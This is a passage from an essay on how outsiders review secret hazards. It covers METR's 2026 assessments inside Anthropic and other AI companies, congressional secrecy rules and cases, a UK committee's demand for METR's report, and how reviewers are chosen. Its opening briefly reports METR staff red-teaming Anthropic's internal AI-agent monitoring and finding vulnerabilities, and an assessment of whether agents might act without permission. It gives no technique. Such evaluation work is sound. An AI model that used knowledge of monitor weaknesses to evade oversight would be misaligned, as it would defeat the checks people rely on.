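One remedy is to let the evaluator attack the safeguards instead of reading about them. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did a similar three-week exercise inside OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working systems,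 but METR had not verified this. Findings like these don't depend much on the evaluator's judgment, because the company's engineers can test the attacks themselves.

METR was also extending its reviews to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might start operating without permission. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine private evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then decide which of their private evidence it could disclose in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report. METR also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies withheld was important to its conclusions.

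METR was less satisfied that month with the part of Anthropic's February risk report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR (2026) judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and said earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

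Some of the evidence behind the February report was private. METR had seen part of it through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In the October 2025 review, Anthropic had asked METR to judge its redactions, including whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests and the public's, and METR had said that they did.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

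Three months after METR criticised the February report, Anthropic let it measure the acceleration for itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question at the company. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

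*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected but could turn down individual requests. METR's evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try those models themselves. They therefore depended on Anthropic's measurements, much as JASON depended on the weapons laboratories' samples of plutonium.

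In mid-October, with two weeks of the study left, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand an AI company's systems as well as the company does. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access is not enough and that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

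METR's main measurement used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The evaluators wanted to know whether the scores of Anthropic's models had risen faster since October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025. To put unreleased and public models on the same timeline, they dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

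| What METR estimated | Result, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

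The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of the test questions is assumed to be distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

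The benchmarks alone would not convince a sceptic of the "about twice" estimate. METR reached it by adding other evidence, much of which Anthropic removed. The evaluators were not unanimous.

METR's estimate of AI's role is even less certain. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, this means that if progress had doubled, it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as the biggest of these. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

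In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish, and most ideas fail however quickly they are tried. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported seeing "signs of life".

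Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had made a narrower claim about well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and called the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

### What Anthropic could cut

The terms on which METR published its assessment worked as follows:

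1. METR chose its methods and wrote its own conclusions.
2. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, whether or not METR agreed.
3. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether a finding depended significantly on them.
4. METR described every cut that mattered to its conclusions, either in a table of evidence or at the relevant point in the text, as far as it could without giving away the contents.

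The table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary of what METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An estimate of algorithmic progress would help readers decide whether the benchmark trend reflects better research, and details of the bottlenecks would help them judge how long the trend might last.

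A list of missing evidence is still useful, and ODNI's 2023 report on the Wuhan laboratory included nothing comparable. Readers of METR's assessment know that the estimates of algorithmic progress exist and that METR found them important, so a regulator or legislator who wanted to reopen the question would know what to ask for.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible for evidence about which techniques have worked, but it is harder to see how every number on the list could do the same. A rival who knew how much faster Anthropic's algorithms are improving would learn that faster progress is possible, but METR had already announced that in its headline.

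In 2025, METR reviewed a few small cuts to Anthropic's own report, such as details of how the company filters training data, and called them justified. In 2026, there were large cuts to METR's own assessment, and METR reported Anthropic's reason for them without saying whether it agreed. It added that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

Besides redacting findings, the company could limit what the public learned by ending a check early. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as the staff time required. But if it had let METR finish and then redacted the answer, METR would still know it, and now nobody outside the company does.

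### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of what an outside reader adds, because METR had both the public and private versions. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that its models wrote a "large majority" of the code it was adding to its products. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

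The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR made its own calculation from the private numbers and found that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

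The public statement was true as far as anyone knew, but it was misleading. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" will imagine a figure comfortably below 2, perhaps 1.5, and will not guess that the company thinks it may already have passed 2. METR could point this out without revealing how Anthropic does its research. Almost any careful person who compared the two versions would have noticed the difference, so the public doesn't need much faith in METR's judgment to believe it.

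(The August figure and the November one measure different things, although both come out near two. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI. METR was comparing the company's recent progress with its own past, whatever the cause.)

METR's companion review, which found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, appeared alongside the assessment on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have changed the company's mind, or Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway. Its lawyers' concerns about what it told investors may also have contributed.

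### Access by permission

METR has no right to enter any of these companies. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator in that position might soften a sentence without being asked, and readers would not know. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

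METR's record is better than this worry would predict. In May it told Anthropic that part of its risk report didn't support its conclusion, and by August it was working inside the company with far more access than before. In November it published the 1.97 figure and disclosed how much Anthropic had cut. But Anthropic has said publicly that it wants outside scrutiny, and throwing out its best-known evaluator would have been embarrassing. A company that had made no such promises could decline to invite METR back, and METR could do nothing except make that public.

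Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In her September 2026 essay, she argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra gives several reasons for publishing evidence. Competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from what each publishes. Scientists outside the industry have better incentives than the companies, because they would suffer in a catastrophe but gain less from going fast. However, they can't join an argument about safety standards if they know much less than the companies do. Published evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators.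 If evaluators deliver only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and nobody will be able to tell.

Cotra offers METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example of how close one can get. METR held back its prompts and code, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's November assessment fell well short of that, because even a careful reader knows only roughly what kinds of evidence the evaluators saw and must take their word for what it showed.

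Cotra accepts that companies will insist on some redactions to protect intellectual property. One reply to her is that without a redacted assessment there would probably have been no assessment, and the public would still have only "not yet by a factor of 2". That is a good reason to welcome METR's work, but it doesn't answer her point about standards. A rule such as "slow down when research has doubled in speed" requires a way of measuring speed that other people can repeat. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, so a company could be on either side of that threshold.

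Anthropic could partly answer the objection without publishing anything more. It could show the redacted evidence to another evaluator it already works with and let that evaluator report whether it reached the same estimate. The World Health Organization did nearly the same with the bird flu papers in Geneva, where a second group of reviewers disagreed with the first.

### Guarding other people's secrets

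METR now holds confidential information from several competing companies, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Stealing information about four companies' unreleased models might be easier from one nonprofit than from the four rich companies themselves.

As of February 2026, METR sorted its information into six levels, from public to information that only the researchers directly involved may discuss. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Only people working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff go through mock questioning to practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR warns staff against revealing names in calendar entries that show up on meeting-room screens,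 and against forecasting on public prediction markets about matters where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, since people could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

Except in official communications, staff must also base any comment about an AI company only on public information. The companies would be unlikely to accept a weaker rule, but this one means a METR researcher who has seen something alarming can't hint at it in an interview, so outsiders shouldn't take the researcher's silence as a good sign.

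In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available AI models at METR's expense, and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR investigated with outside security consultants and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case (METR, 2026). It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

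METR published this account on 31 August, when its staff had been working at Anthropic for less than three weeks. It deserves some credit for this, because admitting to an exposed connection gives cautious companies a reason to share less with it. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's premises and equipment should help if it puts fewer of the company's files on METR's computers. This arrangement also leaves Anthropic in control of the evaluators' tools.

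### What the law requires

Private evaluators mostly depend on AI companies to grant them access voluntarily. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not give evaluators a way to obtain access if a company changes its mind.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Yearly audits may be slow for this purpose. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Auditors will also face Cotra's problem that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. They could still check definite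 things, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it would run.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to use qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. The code makes exceptions for a model at least as safe as one already evaluated this way, and for a company that has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception isn't necessarily a loophole. The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a company doesn't always choose its evaluator.

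Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American law should put evaluators inside the leading laboratories. His outline also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A legal right of access would make evaluators much less dependent on a company's goodwill, because the company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing access. It might also stop a company from cancelling an evaluation halfway through. The public would benefit less if the company kept an unlimited right to redact the evaluators' findings. Lawmakers could limit that right, or require the evaluators to send their full report to a regulator who could overrule redactions.

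## Legislators briefed in secret

A regulator who received an evaluator's full report could act on it only as far as the law allowed, whereas legislators can change the law and stop paying for a secret programme. That should make them the most powerful intermediaries, but they usually learn about secrets on the holder's terms, and most have no training in the subject.

The two best-documented American cases concern surveillance, not a pathogen or a weapon, but much the same rules determine which members of Congress hear about a hazard and whom they may ask for help.

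### Who in Congress hears what

Members of Congress need no security clearance because they hold elected office, but their staff do. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated in May 2026, explains that a representative may have at most two cleared aides, neither of whom can hold the extra clearance for the most sensitive intelligence. Senators also get two, plus a third if they sit on certain committees. The intelligence committees have their own cleared staff, so their members normally have much better help.

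| Group | Members | What it usually hears |
|---|---|---|
| A whole chamber | All senators or all representatives | Occasional closed briefings, often on a crisis or before a vote |
| The intelligence committees | Selected members of each chamber | Most intelligence activities, including covert actions |
| The "Gang of Eight" | The two party leaders in each chamber, plus the top member from each party on each intelligence committee | Covert actions that the president considers exceptionally sensitive |
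| The "Four Corners" | Only the four intelligence committee leaders | Other very sensitive intelligence activities, by custom and not by law |

Members of Congress outside the intelligence committees have to ask for access to the committees' files. The House committee can refuse, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or show them only part of the material. It also decides whether they may bring a cleared aide or take notes.

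The Gang of Eight began as a way to keep Congress better informed. President Carter did not tell either intelligence committee in advance about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that in future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress wrote the arrangement into law that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013).

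Critics say presidents have overused briefings limited to eight congressional leaders. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in 2006 that members at such briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting a briefing, and within 180 days must either inform both full intelligence committees or tell them why not. Neither the eight leaders nor the committees can veto a covert action.

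### Rockefeller's sealed letter

On 17 July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on a secret NSA programme that intercepted some Americans' international communications without a court warrant. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney the same day. He wrote by hand because he was not allowed to tell even a typist about the meeting, according to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*.

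Rockefeller said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it. He needed a lawyer to tell him whether the president could bypass the court, and an engineer to tell him how many people's calls the NSA would pick up. He had only the account of the officials running the programme. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The journalist James Risen, quoted in a timeline of the programme by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

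Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed the programme. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned. Roberts recalled that Rockefeller had supported the programme, and said a senator had many ways to influence the executive branch. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House committee, later called it "nuts" for members to say they could do nothing. He said he had once complained to President Bush and got a policy changed.

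Rockefeller could probably have done more, such as pressing for the whole committee to be told. But in Hoekstra's example, a Republican persuaded a Republican president. If the president disagreed, a member would need the support of colleagues, and Rockefeller was not free to tell them what the problem was. The letter is good evidence that he had doubts that day, because he wrote it before anyone could blame him for the programme. It is weaker evidence that he tried hard to stop it. A sealed letter also protects its author, who can produce it if the secret comes out and never has to mention it otherwise.

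The restrictions may have had no basis in law. According to Secrecy News, Dennis Blair, who was about to become director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee in 2009 that the surveillance programme was not a covert action and so should not have had Gang of Eight limits. The few members briefed in 2003 were best placed to object, but they could not ask a lawyer.

### Hints on the Senate floor

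In 2011, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew a government secret and thought it was wrong, but couldn't reveal it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI seek court orders for records relevant to terrorism investigations. The government had secretly persuaded a court that this power could cover the phone records of millions of people with no connection to terrorism.

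When the law came up for renewal, the two senators and two colleagues proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's official interpretation of it (Senator Wyden's office, *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law*, 2011). On 26 May Wyden (2011) warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of the secret interpretation. The amendment never came to a vote. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, agreed to hold hearings, and the Senate renewed the law the same day.

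Some outsiders worked out roughly what he meant. Infowarrior's *There’s a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a repost of a news article from that week, quotes one who had concluded that the government was collecting some kind of data in bulk, perhaps communication records. Udall had helped by warning about "unfettered" access to data such as a mobile phone company's records. The Justice Department would only point to an official's earlier testimony, which described much more individualized records, such as those from hotels and car rentals.

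The guess was right, but nobody outside could confirm it until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. Before then, a reader had to decide whether to believe two senators who would not explain themselves or an official whose examples sounded harmless. Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) argued after the leak that the senators' track record was a reason to listen the next time they hinted at something. That seems fair, though the public could see that track record only because of an illegal leak.

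Wyden also tried asking a question in public when he already knew the answer. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". This was untrue, but Wyden could not correct it publicly without revealing the secret. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, four years after the senators' hints and two years after the leak.

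### The coronavirus briefing of January 2020

On 24 January 2020, two Senate committees invited all senators to a closed briefing by Anthony Fauci and other health officials on the new coronavirus. The United States had confirmed only two cases, and the Senate was busy with President Trump's impeachment trial. About 14 senators reportedly attended.

Members still said publicly what they thought after closed briefings. After another one on 5 February, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote on Twitter that the administration wasn't taking the virus seriously enough and had not asked for emergency money. He could say this without revealing anything that might help an attacker.

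Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more reassuring in public than in private. On 7 February he and a colleague wrote for Fox News that the country was better prepared than ever for threats like the coronavirus. On 27 February he told a private lunch for a North Carolina business group that the virus spread much more aggressively than anything in recent history and was probably "more akin to the 1918 pandemic". NPR obtained a recording and broadcast it in March. Burr may have changed his mind in those three weeks as the outbreak spread quickly, but he did not give the public the same warning.

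In between, on 13 February, Burr had sold stocks worth between $628,000 and $1.7 million. The market began to crash a week later. Kelly Loeffler, a Republican senator who had publicly thanked officials for the January briefing, and her husband reported a series of sales that began the day of the briefing. She said that outside advisers had made the trades without consulting them. Reporters found these sales because a 2012 law makes members disclose their trades. The law also bars members from trading on nonpublic information they get through their jobs.

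The Justice Department investigated Senators Burr, Loeffler, Feinstein and James Inhofe. It closed the cases on Loeffler, Feinstein and Inhofe in May 2020, and the Senate Ethics Committee dismissed a complaint against Loeffler that June. By then, Burr had given up his chairmanship after the FBI seized his phone. The department told him in January 2021 that it would not charge him, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, ended its inquiry two years later without taking action.

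The inquiries did not publicly establish that anyone had traded on the briefing. Feinstein and Inhofe said they had not attended it, and Burr said he had relied on news reports from Asia. By mid-February, a careful newspaper reader could have had good reason to sell, which makes illegal trading hard to prove. But closing a case does not show that the trades were innocent. The law made members' share trades public, but not what officials had told them, so voters could not compare the warnings senators heard with the reassurance they passed on.

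### Lawful ways to act on a secret

A legislator's boldest option is to read the secret aloud in the chamber, which prosecutors can't charge as a crime because the Constitution bars questioning members "in any other Place" about their speeches and debates in Congress. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the protection covered Gravel and his aides at the meeting, but not the arrangements to publish the papers as a book.

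Very few members have followed Gravel's example, even though the Senate didn't punish him. The chamber can still discipline its members, up to expulsion, and a member who reads out a secret is unlikely to be told others. Wyden had the same protection as Gravel in 2011 but chose to hint at what he knew rather than reveal it.

The intelligence committees can also vote to disclose classified information. The president then has five days to object in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, updated in December 2025. If the president objects, the House committee can take the matter to the full House, and in the Senate it goes to the full chamber in closed session.

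The House committee first used its procedure in early 2018, more than 40 years after Congress began setting up the modern intelligence committees. Its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. The FBI said the memo left out important facts. Trump allowed the memo's release but objected to the Democrats' reply, which came out with redactions about two weeks later. The majority was therefore able to publish its own selection of secret evidence before the Democrats could answer.

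The Senate has never used its procedure for publishing secret information over a president's objection. In April 2014 its intelligence committee voted to release the summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, but sent the text to the executive branch for declassification. The two sides argued about redactions for eight months before the summary came out.

Cutting off money is more forceful. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund, which Congress can refuse to refill each year. Congress barred spending on covert operations in Angola in the 1970s and restricted aid to rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Both operations were already in the news by then, so members could argue for the bans openly. Reagan administration officials got around the Nicaraguan ban by secretly selling arms to Iran and using the profits to fund the rebels.

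Congress puts secret spending limits in classified annexes to the annual intelligence bills. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported that none of these annexes had ever been declassified, so outsiders cannot count the limits. A committee might have stopped a dangerous programme years ago, but voters could not credit it or ask why it had not acted sooner.

Either chamber can instead clear the galleries and debate in private. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* counts 57 such sessions in the Senate from 1929 to 2014, 17 of them on impeachments. The House had held only four since 1830, the latest in 2008. It rejected three requests for another in one day in 2007. Any senator can force a closed session if another seconds the motion. Democrats did this without notice in November 2005 to complain that an inquiry into intelligence on Iraq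 had stalled. The Senate then appointed six members to report on the inquiry's progress.

A closed session would have let Rockefeller explain his doubts to 99 colleagues instead of a handful, but it would not have given him an engineer to consult. Members who reveal what they hear in a closed session risk the same punishments as for other leaks, and the record stays sealed unless the chamber votes to release it.

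Finally, Congress can pass a law ordering declassification, as it did for the September 11 attacks in 2022 and for COVID-19 in 2023. This needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so it works best when a secret is already notorious. The executive branch carries out the declassification and can release much less than the law requires, as it did in its report on the Wuhan laboratory.

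### A British committee asks for METR's report

Congress can use its control over money and laws to make American officials answer to it. A foreign legislature has much less power over a private American company, as a committee of the British House of Commons discovered when it asked to see what METR had learned at Anthropic.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 30 September 2026 and questioned staff from Anthropic and three other developers two weeks later. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne said the committee would accept the missing material in another form. He also asked for the basis for each redaction and set a deadline of 4 December.

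Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, repeated the company's argument that the missing details could help its rivals. White (2026) accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. She gave one reason for all the cuts, so the committee still could not tell whether some were easier to justify than others.

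Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His letter is the latest in the published exchange.

His argument is stronger. MPs don't build AI models, so showing them the report could help rivals only if it leaked or the committee published it. Those risks are real, but Anthropic did not mention them. The company could reduce them by letting members read a numbered copy in a locked room, much as the bird flu experts read the manuscripts and handed them back.

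The members would be in something like Rockefeller's position, with a technical document and little expertise. Commons committees can appoint specialist advisers, which would help a great deal if Anthropic let the advisers read the report too. The government's AI Security Institute also has suitable staff, but the committee has had trouble getting access to them. In September Byrne was still pressing for a date to meet the institute.

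Commons committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records", but they can't enforce it abroad. Byrne's committee could summon White if she is in Britain and order her to produce the report, but she may not have a copy, and the people who certainly do are in California. If someone in Britain refuses an order, the committee can ask the whole House to find them in contempt. The House has not fined anyone since 1666, and a reprimand is now about the worst likely penalty. In 2019 it found Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

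A Commons committee did once obtain an American technology company's secrets. In November 2018 the head of a small American software firm that was suing Facebook visited London with internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The culture committee, which had repeatedly failed to get Mark Zuckerberg to testify, sent an official to the executive's hotel and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He handed over the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages of them the following month. Anthropic's lawyers might well cite this precedent if Byrne offers to keep METR's report confidential.

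## Choosing the reviewers and limiting their conflicts of interest

Almost everyone who reads withheld evidence must first pass a series of checks, which the holder of the evidence usually runs. The holder can therefore influence the verdict by deciding who passes, even if it shows the reviewers every document. Legislators are one exception, because voters choose them and they can hear secrets without a background investigation.

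### How critics drop out

JASON's members nominate new members themselves, but an agency or company usually draws up the list of candidate reviewers, and it can leave a critic off without having to reject one.

Requiring expertise keeps out people who would misread the evidence. In a small field, it also favours people who earn their living from the kind of work under review, as the flu researchers in Geneva did.

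Reviewers of classified evidence next undergo a background investigation, and reviewers of nearly all secret evidence must sign a secrecy agreement. The agreement deters people who might leak, but also people who want to stay free to argue in public. For instance, a professor who writes critical articles about the AI industry would give up a lot by accepting METR's limits on what its staff may say about AI companies.

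Reviewers then disclose their interests. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", the risk that a member is too convinced of something beforehand. Screening for intellectual bias can easily remove critics. When intelligence officials wanted someone to read their draft on the origin of COVID-19, one suggested a disease investigator who had taken no public position. Choosing someone with no public position was a reasonable way to avoid a partisan, but it also ruled out anyone who had studied the question closely and published a conclusion.

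### What a clearance tests

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a long questionnaire that covers topics including foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results against national guidelines on concerns such as allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and the handling of protected information.

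In the guidelines, "judgment" means the prudence of someone who can be trusted with secrets. An applicant could pass without knowing how a virus spreads or whether an AI benchmark measures anything useful. A clearance therefore shows the public that the government expects the reviewer to be loyal and discreet, but gives them almost no reason to think the reviewer's verdict is likely to be right.

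Clearances go almost entirely to US citizens, and under the foreign influence test, close relatives abroad can count against an applicant. These restrictions shrink the pool of reviewers in fields where many of the best researchers are foreign or have family overseas, though they may be a sensible precaution against spies.

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how the clearance process can remove a critic. The physicist had led the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and he later advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a security board found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his attitude to the hydrogen bomb disturbing. He had also lied to security officers during the war, so his opinions were not the only issue. The Energy Department voided the decision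 in 2022, long after his death.

### Balance and openness by law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most panels of outsiders that advise the US executive branch. It requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view their members represent, and agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. Committees normally have to announce their meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. An agency head can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, among other things, but must give written reasons. A committee that holds closed meetings must still publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

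Many arrangements for judging secret hazards fall outside the Act. It exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials, such as the group that reviews Homeland Security's biodefence projects, and committees that the CIA or ODNI sets up. It also covers only advice to the government, so it doesn't apply to evaluators an AI company invites in. Even where the Act applies, its balance requirement is weak. The Act doesn't say which points of view matter for a given subject, and courts have disagreed about whether judges can decide if a committee is balanced.

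A criminal conflict-of-interest law also bars outside experts who serve as temporary government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but agencies can waive it. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA regularly granted waivers, either because the interest was too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity or because the need for the person's services outweighed the potential conflict. The second reason allows an agency to keep an adviser with a substantial conflict when it can't easily find anyone else who knows as much.

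Public meetings make interested parties easier to spot, though they don't keep them away. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing on a drug made by Sprout Pharmaceuticals. Many members of the public who spoke for approval had received money from the company, for travel and the like, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug. A well-informed person in the audience could make that connection, which no outsider could do if the meeting were closed.

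Members appointed to provide balance can have industry ties too. The FDA's committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who are supposed to bring the public's perspective. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these members' ties to advocacy groups funded by drug companies than to the scientists' conflicts.

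### The members of the bird flu board

The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members to the NSABB, an advisory committee of this kind. In 2012 they included microbiologists, a public health specialist and a retired judge, but profession was a poor guide to how members would vote. David Relman and Michael Imperiale, who both study microbes, took opposite sides on Fouchier's paper. An official who wanted a balance of opinions as well as professions would have had to ask candidates what they thought, and could just as easily have used the answers to appoint people who shared the official's view.

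The conflict rules didn't fully deal with the members' ties to NIH either. Imperiale's worry about offending the agency came from working in a field with one very large funder, and had little to do with owning shares or taking fees from a company.

In July 2014, NIH emailed 11 long-serving members, nearly half the board, to say their time on it was over. The news came within days of reports that government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and had found forgotten vials of smallpox, so the board lost much of its experience just when people had reason to consult it.

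The replacements had an innocent explanation, since advisory committees are supposed to bring in new people and these members had served much longer than a normal term. But an agency tired of a troublesome board might also replace that many members at once, and outsiders had no good way to tell the difference. If NIH had staggered the departures on dates fixed in advance, it would have kept more of the board's experience and given people less reason to be suspicious.

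### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

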